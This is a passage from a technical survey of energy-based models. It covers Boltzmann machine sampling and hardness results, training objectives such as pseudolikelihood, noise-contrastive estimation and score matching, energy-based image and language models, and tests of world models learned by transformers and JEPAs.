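Béreux and colleagues describe how sampling is fast in a new machine but slows as it trains. Each time the machine learns another major pattern in the data, it undergoes something like the phase transition in which a cooling magnet becomes magnetized in one direction. Sampling slows sharply at these points, just when training needs accurate gradients to place the new pattern correctly.

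The first such patterns are the directions in which the data vary most, and a standard calculation can find them before training starts. Béreux and colleagues therefore build these directions into a simple machine, using a method that needs no long sampling runs, and begin ordinary training from there. For sampling, they save copies of the machine from different stages of training and swap configurations between these copies instead of between temperatures. These swaps succeed more often than swaps between temperatures because clusters separate gradually during training. The difficulty also depends on the data, since more rounds of sampling are enough for ordinary collections of digits or small photographs but not for strongly clustered data such as human genomes.

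*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (2026) raises a related problem. The theory of training assumes that the machine has reached equilibrium, but in practice it is trained with short sampling runs, usually at a fixed temperature. As the weights grow, the same temperature can produce very different sampling behaviour.

### Deep belief networks and the estimation of Z

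In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh stacked restricted Boltzmann machines into a deep belief network. They trained the first machine on the data and each later machine on the hidden-unit activity of the one below it. To generate a configuration, the network runs Gibbs sampling in the top two layers and then makes a single pass down to the visible units.

Stacking let researchers train many layers without sampling from all of them together. But each layer learns without feedback from the layers above it, and the finished network no longer has one easily computed energy for a visible configuration. Deep Boltzmann machines kept a single energy for all the layers, but inferring the values of their hidden units took about 25 to 50 times as long as one upward pass, which made these models impractical for large datasets.

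Researchers also needed Z to measure how well a machine had learned. In 2008, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Iain Murray estimated it with annealed importance sampling, a method that Radford Neal had published in 2001. For a machine with N units, it works as follows:

1. Start with β at zero, where every configuration is equally likely and Z is exactly 2^N, and draw a configuration at random.
2. Raise β by a small amount d and record the factor exp(−d × E) for the current configuration.
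3. Update the units a few times at the new β, then repeat the previous step until β reaches 1.
4. Multiply the recorded factors together. The average product over many runs, multiplied by 2^N, is the estimate of Z.

For the lamp room, a single jump from 0 to 1 is enough. The average of exp(−E) over the eight rooms is 0.429, and multiplying by 8 gives the correct Z of 3.43. In a large machine, almost every random configuration has a very high energy, so a single jump would nearly always miss the configurations that contribute most to Z. The small steps guide each run towards them.

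The method does not guarantee an accurate estimate of Z. If every run misses a region of low energy, the estimate is too small and the machine appears to fit the data better than it does. In the lamp room example, missing the state "night, lamp off, dark" would reduce the estimate to 2.43 and make every other state seem 41% more probable than it is.

### Proved limits

Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* that no general method can remove these difficulties efficiently if P does not equal NP. In that case, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the probability that an arbitrary restricted machine assigns to an arbitrary configuration, even to within a factor of exp(Kn), where n is the number of visible units and K is any constant.

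The proof uses machines with large weights, in which the lowest energy determines Z almost entirely. A rough estimate of Z would therefore give an estimate of the lowest energy, and approximating the lowest energy closely enough is NP-hard. The result still holds if the machine has no more hidden units than visible ones and the weights grow only slightly faster than n.

Long and Servedio also proved that sampling is hard. Someone who could sample efficiently could estimate how often the first unit takes its more common value, fix the unit at that value, and repeat this for each remaining unit. Multiplying the estimated frequencies would give an efficient estimate of the probability of one complete configuration, which the first result rules out. Under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently, no polynomial-time method can sample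 from every restricted machine's distribution to within a total variation distance of 1/12. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Finding the weights can be hard too. According to *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (2018), Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan proved this for general models with pairwise links and hidden variables, under the same assumption. In their construction, the hidden variables simulate the parts of a logic circuit so that the visible variables represent random solutions to a satisfiability problem. This requires many hidden variables linked to each other, and a restricted machine has no links between hidden variables.

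These are worst-case results, and some machines are easy to sample from. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (Feng, Guo and Yang, 2026) proves that mixing is fast if no bias is negative and every link has a positive weight above some fixed minimum. The number of rounds grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of units, however strong the links are. With negative weights, mixing can take exponentially long once the parameters pass a critical threshold, and sampling becomes NP-hard in general.

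Strong links alone therefore do not make sampling slow. In Feng and colleagues' easy case, every link and bias favours turning units on, so there is no competing region of low energy. The lamp room's machine falls outside this case, since its biases are −4 and one of its weights is −5. Most useful world models would too, because they have to represent facts that exclude one another.

### Why the field moved to directly trained networks

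Deep belief networks were most useful for initialising other networks. Researchers trained the layers as Boltzmann machines, then copied the weights into an ordinary network and trained that network on labelled examples. Better ways to set initial weights, larger labelled datasets and faster processors soon made the Boltzmann machine stage unnecessary. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with a network trained directly on labelled photographs.

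An ordinary network gets its gradient from backpropagation, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass. This takes the same amount of computation throughout training, whereas a Boltzmann machine needs more sampling as it improves. Autoregressive generative models have the same advantage as ordinary networks, because their exact likelihood can be computed without sampling from the model. Other energy-based models also avoid the free-running phase, through methods such as score matching and noise-contrastive estimation.

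Restricted Boltzmann machines are still useful in some sciences. Béreux and colleagues say these models work particularly well on small tables of discrete data, such as genetic sequences and recordings of neurons, and are among the most reliable ways to generate synthetic human genomes. Scientists can also inspect the weights to see which variables depend on each other, if the sampling during training was good enough to make the weights meaningful.

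### Sampling hardware

Some engineers hope to avoid slow sampling by building circuits that behave like Boltzmann machines. In *On the Challenges of Physical Implementations of RBMs*, Dumoulin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) used software to simulate three limitations of such hardware, modelled on the D-Wave Two quantum computer: imprecise weights, a limited range of weights and missing connections between units. They concluded that designers should concentrate on the missing connections.

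Jelinčič and colleagues, most of them at the hardware company Extropic, designed a chip made entirely of ordinary transistors. They built and measured its basic component, a circuit that produces a fresh random bit about every 100 nanoseconds. At one update per 100 nanoseconds, the lamp room would take about 49 seconds to leave the dark room with a penalty of 20, and about 750 years with a penalty of 40. The wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, and a faster circuit shortens it only by a constant factor.

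Jelinčič and colleagues therefore changed the model as well as the hardware. In simulations on small black-and-white pictures of clothing, a single Boltzmann machine improved at first, then stalled and got worse as its samples became too correlated. They replaced it with a chain of two to eight machines, each of which removes part of the noise from a picture. Strong links to the noisy input keep each machine's output close to that input, so sampling rarely has to cross a high barrier. Because the input is clamped, these links don't slow the sampling.

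The results of Jelinčič and colleagues show that this only makes the tradeoff milder, although they describe it as "entirely bypassing" the tradeoff. The chain also eventually became unstable because complicated barriers developed among the hidden units. They stabilised it with a penalty on total correlation, which limits how strongly the units in each machine depend on each other. Adding hidden units without adding connections or sampling time could make the pictures worse.

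They estimate that the chip would use about 10,000 times less energy per picture than a graphics processor. This estimate combines measurements of the random-bit circuit with simulations and a physical model of the other parts, and applies to one simple benchmark. For small colour photographs, they had to add an ordinary neural network to translate between pictures and binary units. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) similarly runs a neural network on a graphics processor and does the random sampling on a probabilistic computer.

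## Training an energy without computing the normaliser

Boltzmann machines are slow to train because the gradient of log Z requires samples from the model. Researchers have therefore looked for training objectives in which Z cancels or is learned as another parameter. Dai and Du show that these methods, like maximum likelihood, are contrastive, meaning that they lower the energy of the data relative to other configurations. The choice of those other configurations largely determines what a method fails to learn.

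### Pseudolikelihood

Pseudolikelihood, which Julian Besag proposed in the 1970s, predicts each part of a configuration from all the others. Training makes the product of these predictions as large as possible:

PL(x) = p(x1 | all other parts) × ... × p(xn | all other parts)

Pseudolikelihood replaces the probability of x with a product of factors, each the probability of one part of x given the rest. Each factor involves only x and the configurations that differ from it in that part, so the normaliser Z cancels. For a yes/no variable, the factor is 1 / (1 + exp(E(x) − E(x′))), where E is the energy and x′ is x with that variable switched. For thirty such variables, the factors require 60 terms in total, while Z has more than a billion.

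In the lamp room, switching any one variable in "night, lamp off, dark" breaks the brightness rule and adds 4 to the energy. Each factor is therefore 0.982, and their product is 0.947. This product measures only how much better the room fits than its immediate neighbours do, whereas the room's probability is 0.292.

The method therefore learns little about the relative weight of regions that a single change can't connect. Suppose the penalty for breaking the rule is 20, and a training error raises the energy of the dark room by 3. The model's probability for that room falls from 0.30 to 0.02, but all three factors stay within a ten-millionth of 1. With unlimited data the method would still find the right energies, because the nearly impossible rooms in between would eventually appear, but no realistic dataset contains them.

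Many language models have trained on a related task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and Dai and Du count it as energy-based.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced noise-contrastive estimation in 2010. It mixes the data with an equal number of "noise" configurations from a distribution q whose probabilities are known, and trains the model to tell the two apart. The model's odds that x came from the data are:

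odds(x) = exp(−E(x) − c) / q(x)

Here c is a trainable number that takes the place of log Z. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct label, "data" or "noise". The best possible odds are p(x) / q(x), where p is the true data distribution, so exp(−E(x) − c) must equal p(x) at the optimum. Since p sums to one, c must then equal log Z.

Suppose the noise for the lamp room picks each of the eight configurations with probability 0.125. The dark room has probability 0.292 in the data, so its odds should be 0.292 / 0.125 = 2.34. Because its energy is 0, c must be 1.23, which is the logarithm of the room's Z of 3.43. The odds for "night, lamp off, bright" should be only 0.043.

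Because the noise covers both dark and bright rooms, this method does learn their relative weight. When it fails, the usual reason is that the noise is too easy to recognise. In a house with thirty rooms like this one, real configurations never break the brightness rule, while uniform noise breaks it in 15 rooms on average. A classifier that rejects a house only when more than five rooms break the rule would accept every real house and mistake only about one noise example in 6,000 for a real one.

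That classifier would also accept a house with one impossible room. Training would hardly ever correct it, because uniform noise produces a house with exactly one impossible room about once in 36 million examples. An energy can therefore do very well at its training task and still miss the kind of incoherence that matters. Noise that is harder to tell from real data helps, and some researchers generate it with a language model, whose mistakes are much less obvious.

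### Score matching

Hyvärinen's score matching (2005) applies to continuous variables, such as pixel brightness. It fits the gradient of the energy, the direction and steepness of its slope at each point. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and the normaliser Z is the same for every x, Z has no effect on the gradient.

The aim is to make the model's gradient match that of the data distribution, which is unknown. Hyvärinen showed that minimising the mismatch is the same as minimising this average over the data:

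average of ½ × |gradient of E|² − (sum of the second derivatives of E)

The first term favours energies that are flat at the data points, and the second favours energies that curve upwards around them, so together they put the data at local minima of the energy.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works without Z. Let E(x) = (x − m)² / (2v), a bowl centred on m whose width depends on v. The slope is (x − m)/v and the second derivative is 1/v. If S is the average squared distance of the data from m, the objective is S/(2v²) − 1/v. This is lowest when v = S, so training sets v to the variance of the data around m.

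The method takes a lot of computation, because the second derivatives usually need a separate calculation for each variable. It also has trouble learning how the data are divided between separated regions. Suppose the data form two clusters, centred on −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the left cluster's share of the data from 50% to 90% leaves the slopes inside both clusters almost unchanged. It shifts the ridge between them by about 0.11, but the ridge is ten standard deviations from either centre, where there are no data.

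### From denoising to diffusion models

In 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that adding noise to the data removes the need for second derivatives. Take a data point x, add random noise with standard deviation σ to get y, and minimise:

average of |gradient of E at y − (y − x)/σ²|²

This trains the downhill direction at y to point back towards x. Many originals could have produced the same y, so the model learns the average direction back. Vincent proved that this average is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy data. The resulting energy describes a blurred version of the data distribution.

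Blurring also helps with separated clusters. If σ is 20 in the example above, noisy points often land midway between the clusters. The best estimate of such a point's original position is about −8 if the left cluster holds 90% of the data, and 0 if each holds half, so the gradient now depends on the clusters' relative weight. However, a blur this wide hides their shape.

Yang Song and Stefano Ermon (2019) therefore trained one network at many noise levels. To generate a picture, they started from pure noise and followed the learned gradients from the highest noise level to the lowest, which settles the overall layout first and then fills in detail. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had introduced diffusion models in 2015 by training a model to reverse a gradual process of adding noise. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues showed that the two approaches lead to almost the same training task.

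A diffusion model doesn't necessarily have an energy. Its network usually outputs one number per pixel, and together these numbers give the direction in which to change the picture. These directions are the gradient of an energy only if the effect of pixel A on the output for pixel B equals the effect of B on the output for A. Without this symmetry, following the directions could lead back to the starting picture, which is impossible if every step lowers the energy. A perfectly trained network would have this symmetry because the true directions are a gradient, but a real network has it only approximately.

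Making the network output a single number and using its gradient as the direction guarantees that there is an energy. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) describes a 2023 diffusion model that Du and others built this way. The model has a separate energy at each noise level.

### Deep networks and short sampling runs

Other researchers kept the maximum likelihood gradient and accepted rough samples. Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch (2019) trained deep networks with short runs of Langevin sampling, in which every step moves the picture downhill and adds random noise:

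new x = x − η × (gradient of E at x) + noise

Here η is the step size. Runs started either from pure noise or from a replay buffer, a store of earlier samples. Like contrastive divergence, the method avoids calculating Z but leaves a bias. It produced coherent 32 × 32 pixel images.

Training was unstable, and more so in deeper networks. The bias is greatest when the sampler misses the model's low-energy regions, and the network can learn an energy that the sampler cannot descend. The likelihood also depends only on differences between energies, so their overall level can drift. Du and Mordatch penalised large energies and limited how sharply the network's output could change. According to Lee and colleagues, later work improved the method but stayed at 32 × 32 pixels or used less varied images.

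### An energy for whole images

Lee and colleagues scaled this approach up in October 2026 with the Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM), whose largest version has 609 million parameters. TEM assigns a single energy to a whole image, given a class such as "lemon". The model works on 256 × 256 images compressed from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The network computes energies at three depths and adds them to get the total. Sampling from each separately suggests that the early energy controls texture, the middle one layout and the last one the general subject.

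Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of samples from the model's own 40-step runs. 99% of these runs start from a replay buffer. Training also makes the network's internal features for real images resemble those of DINOv2, a separately trained vision network. In a 122-million-parameter version, matching DINOv2's features more than halved the error. Much of the progress therefore comes from what DINOv2 had already learned, rather than from the energy objective.

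The error measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the two collections' averages and spreads. For one feature with mean m and standard deviation s, it would be:

(m_real − m_generated)² + (s_real − s_generated)²

The full version also compares how the features vary together. A lower FID is better. FID measures both quality and variety, but not whether the parts of any particular picture fit together.

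Most leading image models improve their FID with classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's output with and without the class label and exaggerates the difference. This makes the pictures more typical of their class but less varied. Lee and colleagues compare TEM with published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | Kind | 256 pixels, unguided | 256 pixels, guided | 512 pixels, unguided | 512 pixels, guided |
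|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEM-XL | Energy-based | 3.82 | – | 8.24 | – |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 9.62 | 2.27 | 12.03 | 3.04 |
| SiT-XL/2 + REPA | Flow | 5.9 | 1.42 | – | 2.08 |
| MaskGIT | Masked prediction | 6.18 | – | 7.32 | – |
| VAR-d30 | Autoregressive | – | 1.92 | – | – |
| GigaGAN | Adversarial | 3.45 | – | – | – |

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models, and SiT-XL/2 + REPA also learns from DINOv2. VAR-d30 generates a picture in successively finer versions instead of pixel by pixel. All these comparison models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer flow model in *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (2026) has a much better FID than TEM at both image sizes. Its 1.58 at 512 pixels is better than any figure in the table, but its 1.51 at 256 pixels is slightly worse than the 1.42 of the guided SiT-XL/2 + REPA.

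TEM's lead over unguided diffusion models is also less clear than it looks. Its FID is 7.63 with the 40 sampling steps used in training, 3.82 with 60 and 4.72 with 80. Like guidance, the extra steps make pictures more typical and less varied. Between 40 and 60 steps, precision (the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones) rises from 0.65 to 0.76, while recall (the share of real pictures that the generated ones cover) falls from 0.65 to 0.57. A lightly guided DiT-XL/2 does slightly better at the same precision, with a higher recall of 0.62 and a lower FID of 3.22. However, guidance needs two network evaluations per step, and TEM needs only one.

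Training TEM took less than a quarter of the computation used to train DiT-XL/2. Drawing negative samples makes each training image take about 30 times as much computation as in a diffusion model, but TEM needs far fewer training steps. Generating an image with TEM took about half as much computation as with an unguided DiT-XL/2 at 250 steps. This last figure assumes that most runs continue from earlier samples, and faster samplers can reduce the number of steps a diffusion model needs.

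Using an explicit energy had previously made image quality much worse. Equilibrium Matching, a 2025 method, learns a single gradient field for all noise levels, but Lee and colleagues report that its versions with an explicit energy had FIDs above 73 in a small configuration.

However, TEM's energies are not calibrated log-probabilities. Lee and colleagues use a step size of 500 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the standard Langevin formula, these settings give a temperature of about 0.0000025 instead of 1. The sampler therefore moves almost straight downhill in energy, and exp(−E) doesn't describe how often it produces each picture.

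### Combining classes and detecting unfamiliar images

TEM can combine two classes without retraining by adding their energies. Lee and colleagues show pictures of a white shark in a car mirror, a border collie in a field of rapeseed, and strawberries in a petri dish, but they selected these pictures and don't report a success rate.

Success was measured on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, using a 122-million-parameter model. The model learned to place one object at a given position, and adding the energies for several positions specified an object at each. A trained detector then checked whether the objects were there.

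| Objects requested | TEM | Composable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| 3 | 27.4% | 26.2% |

If the objects succeeded or failed independently, TEM would place all three correctly about 87% of the time. It does so only 27.4% of the time, so adding energies causes failures that don't occur when each requirement is handled alone. The sum may count the requirement of realism three times, or the sampler may miss the few scenes that meet every requirement.

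The energy can also flag images unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues measured how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher energy than a random ImageNet image (chance is 50%). TEM averaged 71.7% over four collections of unfamiliar images, while a score based on DiT-XL/2's denoising error averaged 59.8%. SiT-XL/2 + REPA, which had the same help from DINOv2 as TEM, averaged 54.9%, so DINOv2's help alone doesn't explain TEM's higher average. The tests didn't measure whether the energy detects incoherence.

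### Energy-Based Transformers

For text, recent energy-based models avoid negative samples by training the downhill search itself. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built a transformer that takes the text so far and a candidate prediction, and outputs one energy for the pair. The candidate is a list of probabilities for the next token, which starts out random. The model improves it by moving downhill on the energy, usually for two or three steps. Training compares the result with the correct token, using the same loss as an ordinary language model, and adjusts the energy so that the search ends closer to that token.

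This loss does not include Z, but training with it shapes the energy mainly along the paths the search takes. It also favours a single low-energy valley around each answer, which causes trouble when many different answers are good. In small tests of generating pictures from captions, hundreds of photographs could fit a caption about a giraffe, and the model often produced a blurred average. The problem is smaller for text because one list of probabilities can represent several possible next tokens.

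Gladstone and colleagues compared their Energy-Based Transformer with Transformer++, a standard modern recipe, at sizes of up to 800 million parameters. Their main result is that the Energy-Based Transformer had an up to 35% higher scaling rate, which is how fast the error falls as one adds data, parameters or computation. A model can have a higher scaling rate and still make more errors.

In one comparison with matched training, Transformer++ predicted held-out text slightly better than the Energy-Based Transformer, with a perplexity of 31.36 against 33.43. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. The Energy-Based Transformer did better on three of four other datasets, including mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). These figures measure how well the models predict the text of the problems and answers, not how many problems they solve.

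Each search step requires a forward pass, a backward pass to find the direction that lowers the energy, and another backward pass to train through that step. The model also processes twice as many positions, one for each real token and one for each prediction. Training with one search step takes about 3.33 times as much computation per token as ordinary training, and training with two takes 6.66 times as much.

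The 35% figure doesn't apply to computation. *Transformers Energized*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Energy-Based Transformers needed about 10 times as much computation to reach the same perplexity, and improved only 3% faster as computation grew. If both curves were simple power laws with exponents 3% apart, the energy-based model would catch up only after computation had grown by a factor of about 10³⁴. With a 35% difference, the factor would be about 7,000. The measurements aren't precise enough to take the 10³⁴ figure literally, but they give little reason to expect the energy-based model to catch up at any practical size.

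Unlike Transformer++, however, the energy-based model can spend more computation on a single token. Taking more steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate improved its perplexity by up to 29%. Larger language models can also use more computation by writing out their reasoning, but the models in this experiment were too small to benefit from that. When the energy-based model had little training data, choosing among ten candidates sometimes gave worse results than choosing between two, probably because the search found a wrong prediction with low energy. More training reduced the problem.

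Rudraraju (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers*, found no independent replication of the scaling result as of May 2026. TEM doesn't count as one because it uses a different training method and shares two authors with the original work.

### NRGPT and OpenEBFM

*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) makes each layer of a transformer a step along the gradient of an energy. Every layer therefore has to use the same weights, whereas a transformer's layers normally have different ones. Each token has its own energy, which depends on the tokens before it. The energy provably falls, after an initial period, only under restrictions on the size and direction of the steps, and the best-performing models don't necessarily satisfy them.

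Dehmamy and colleagues trained models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the average negative log-probability per token on held-out text.

| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 124 million | 2.921 |
| GPT with one repeated layer | 85 million | 3.454 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.467 |

NRGPT's perplexity is about 1.7 times that of the ordinary GPT. The repeated-layer GPT has no energy function and does almost as badly, which suggests that sharing weights between layers is the main cause. The energy formulation requires that sharing, so it can't easily avoid the problem.

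Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) released OpenEBFM, a larger model with up to 1.03 billion parameters, along with its weights and training code. At each position, the model starts with a random hidden vector, computes an energy for that vector and the text so far, and moves the vector one step in a direction that lowers the energy. An ordinary softmax then uses the adjusted vector to predict the next token. The training loss is the usual one for next-token prediction, which favours steps that help the prediction but does not directly require low energy to mean that the text is coherent.

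Pu and colleagues compared OpenEBFM with GPT models trained on the same number of tokens. After training on one collection of text, OpenEBFM with 26 layers averaged 44.7% accuracy on 19 question sets, against 39.8% for GPT. After training on two other collections, it led by more than four points. The models differed much less in predicting text, with 0.93 against 0.94 bits per byte when both trained on OpenWebText. Most of the GPT accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points and most of OpenEBFM's are not, which suggests that the GPTs answered samples of 500 questions and OpenEBFM answered the full sets. Sampling error alone would be unlikely to explain a four- or five-point gap in the average.

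The more serious limitation is that Pu and colleagues compare OpenEBFM with GPT on equal training data but not at equal computation. OpenEBFM needs more computation for the same data because every batch requires extra passes and second derivatives. Common software for splitting a model across processors doesn't yet handle second derivatives efficiently, so the whole model has to fit on one graphics processor.

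None of these language models gives one energy to a complete text. Energy-Based Transformers score a candidate for the next token, NRGPT has an energy for each token, and OpenEBFM scores a hidden vector. Adding these energies along a sentence doesn't generally give a valid score for the whole, because each has an arbitrary zero point that can change with the preceding text. Multiplying the models' next-token probabilities still gives the probability of the whole text, as with any autoregressive model. Pu and colleagues suggest optimising whole sentences under a single energy to improve long-range consistency, but leave this for future work.

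## World models built each way

A model trained only to predict the next move can learn a good deal about the place it moves through, but its predictions alone don't show how much. Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied this problem with taxi rides through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The training data included no map of the real street network, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets joining them.

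### A street map learned from directions

The models passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the city. The next turn they rated most likely was legal almost 100% of the time, and a simple classifier could identify the taxi's current intersection from a model's internal activity in more than 90% of cases. One model was trained only on shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

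Vafa and colleagues show why a next-move test can mislead. In their version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without using the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is legal many moves later.

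Their own tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the model should accept the same ones after each. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model reproduces the real differences in which continuations are legal. The maximum score on each test is 1.

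Vafa and colleagues also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The last four columns give the share of routes that stayed valid when they replaced 0%, 1%, 10% or 75% of turns.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | 0% | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with noise in the distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
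| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The models trained on efficient routes broke down after very few detours. The model trained on random walks performed well until detours became extremely common, but still failed the compression test half the time.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a check, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's real street map, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

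Training data made a similar difference for models of the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on artificially generated games did well. Language models available in early 2024 also had trouble with small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on the compression test.

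### Looking inside the taxi model

In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues tested whether sequence models apply what they have learned to new tasks with the same underlying structure. According to *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), the follow-up found limits to this transfer and evidence that the models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. Such a model would tend to group two street corners miles apart if a taxi could go only north or east from each.

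Beckmann and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the random-walk taxi model by studying its internal activity instead of its routes. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activity over all the times the taxi was there. Comparing new activity with these averages identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

To test whether the network uses the position that can be read from it, Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity. They removed the pattern for the taxi's true intersection and added the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. Adding the pattern for a random intersection had this effect in only 8%. A similar experiment showed that the model had learned which intersections the streets connect.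 When a turn followed an injected position, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

So the model had a good map but still produced routes that implied a bad one. Beckmann and colleagues trace this to how the network stores positions. It packs the patterns for about 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these errors don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

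The signal weakened most on journeys unlike those in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs of points used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. The compression test had a related problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still tracked its position correctly. A low score can therefore reflect a difficult journey ahead rather than an error about the current position.

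Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so an accurate map is evidently not enough for reliable navigation.

The favourable result also depends on the training data. In a model of the same size trained on noisy shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 17.1% of intersections with 90% accuracy. A classifier recovered the next intersection for 12.2% of turns in that model, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore still looks right for the shortest-route model. Both models used the same kind of network to predict one token at a time, so left-to-right prediction alone neither prevents nor guarantees a coherent map.

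The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models that also learn to predict their own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a classifier could recover 94.8% of streets when a small random-walk model had this added objective, up from 81.9% without it. Success on detours barely changed, rising from 77.5% to 78.5%. Predicting an internal state instead of a token is also the central idea of JEPA.

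### Interactive video, frame by frame

Interactive video models apply the same method to pictures. The model generates the next frame from the recent frames and the player's latest input, then uses that frame to help generate the one after it. Among the examples in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), DIAMOND, Oasis and DreamerV4 imitate existing games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike, while Genie and HunyuanWorld generate new worlds to explore.

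A model that generates frames in order can produce each frame in different ways. IRIS predicts a series of discrete visual symbols, while DIAMOND uses diffusion. A video model can therefore be autoregressive over time and use a method related to energy-based models, such as diffusion, within each frame.

A world model can keep objects and places consistent only if it retains information about them while they are out of view. Suppose a model generates 20 frames a second and conditions on the last 100, which cover five seconds. If a player looks away from a red door for six seconds, the model no longer has any frames that show the door, and it may be blue when the player turns back. Each frame would still look right on its own, just as every turn can be legal in an incoherent set of taxi routes.

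The compression test suggests that a better check than picture quality is whether a room looks the same and responds to the same actions in the same way when a player reaches it by two different paths. A longer context window or a stored representation of the place helps with this, but smooth motion between frames is little evidence that the model has either.

### How a JEPA learns

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues built for learning from recorded video and actions, shows step by step how a JEPA learns to predict representations instead of pixels:

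1. An encoder network turns the current frame into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding.
2. A predictor network takes this embedding and an action, and outputs a predicted embedding for the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into an embedding.
4. The squared distance between the predicted and real embeddings is the prediction error, which serves as the energy of this frame, action and next frame together.

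Training lowers this energy for recorded transitions. The encoder and predictor learn together, so the encoder can drop details that are hard to predict and don't affect what happens next, such as the exact flicker of a shadow.

This freedom causes the design's main difficulty, called collapse. If the encoder gives every frame the same embedding, the predictor can output that embedding every time and make no errors. The energy is then zero for every transition, possible or impossible. In the lamp room, a dark room would get the same energy as a bright one after the lamp is switched on at night. LeCun's example of an autoencoder that copies its input fails in the same way.

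Researchers have several remedies:

- **Frozen encoder.** DINO-WM takes its encoder from DINOv2, the pretrained vision network, and trains only the predictor. The embeddings can't collapse, but they also can't adapt to the task.
- **Slowly changing target.** Many JEPAs encode the real next frame with a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and training sends no gradient through it. This often works, but Maes and colleagues note that in general it doesn't minimise any well-defined objective.
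- **Spread and independence penalties.** PLDM adds terms that keep the embedding's numbers varied and unrelated to each other. Its full objective has seven terms, which makes it hard to tune.
- **Gaussian constraint.** LeWorldModel requires the embeddings of many different frames to follow a bell curve in every direction.

Checking for a bell curve directly in 192 dimensions would be hard, so Maes and colleagues measure the embeddings along 1,024 random directions and apply a standard statistical test to the values from each direction. They add the average test result to the prediction error with a weight of 0.1. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this method: if the embeddings follow the right bell curve along every direction, they follow it in the full space. A collapsed encoder fails the test badly because all its embeddings fall on a single point along every direction.

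The constraint partly replaces the negative samples used in other energy-based models. If the embeddings match the target exactly, the squared distance between two unrelated frames averages 384, twice the number of dimensions. An accurate prediction therefore has much lower energy than an unrelated frame. But this average doesn't guarantee high energy for a nearly correct frame, such as one with a single impossible detail.

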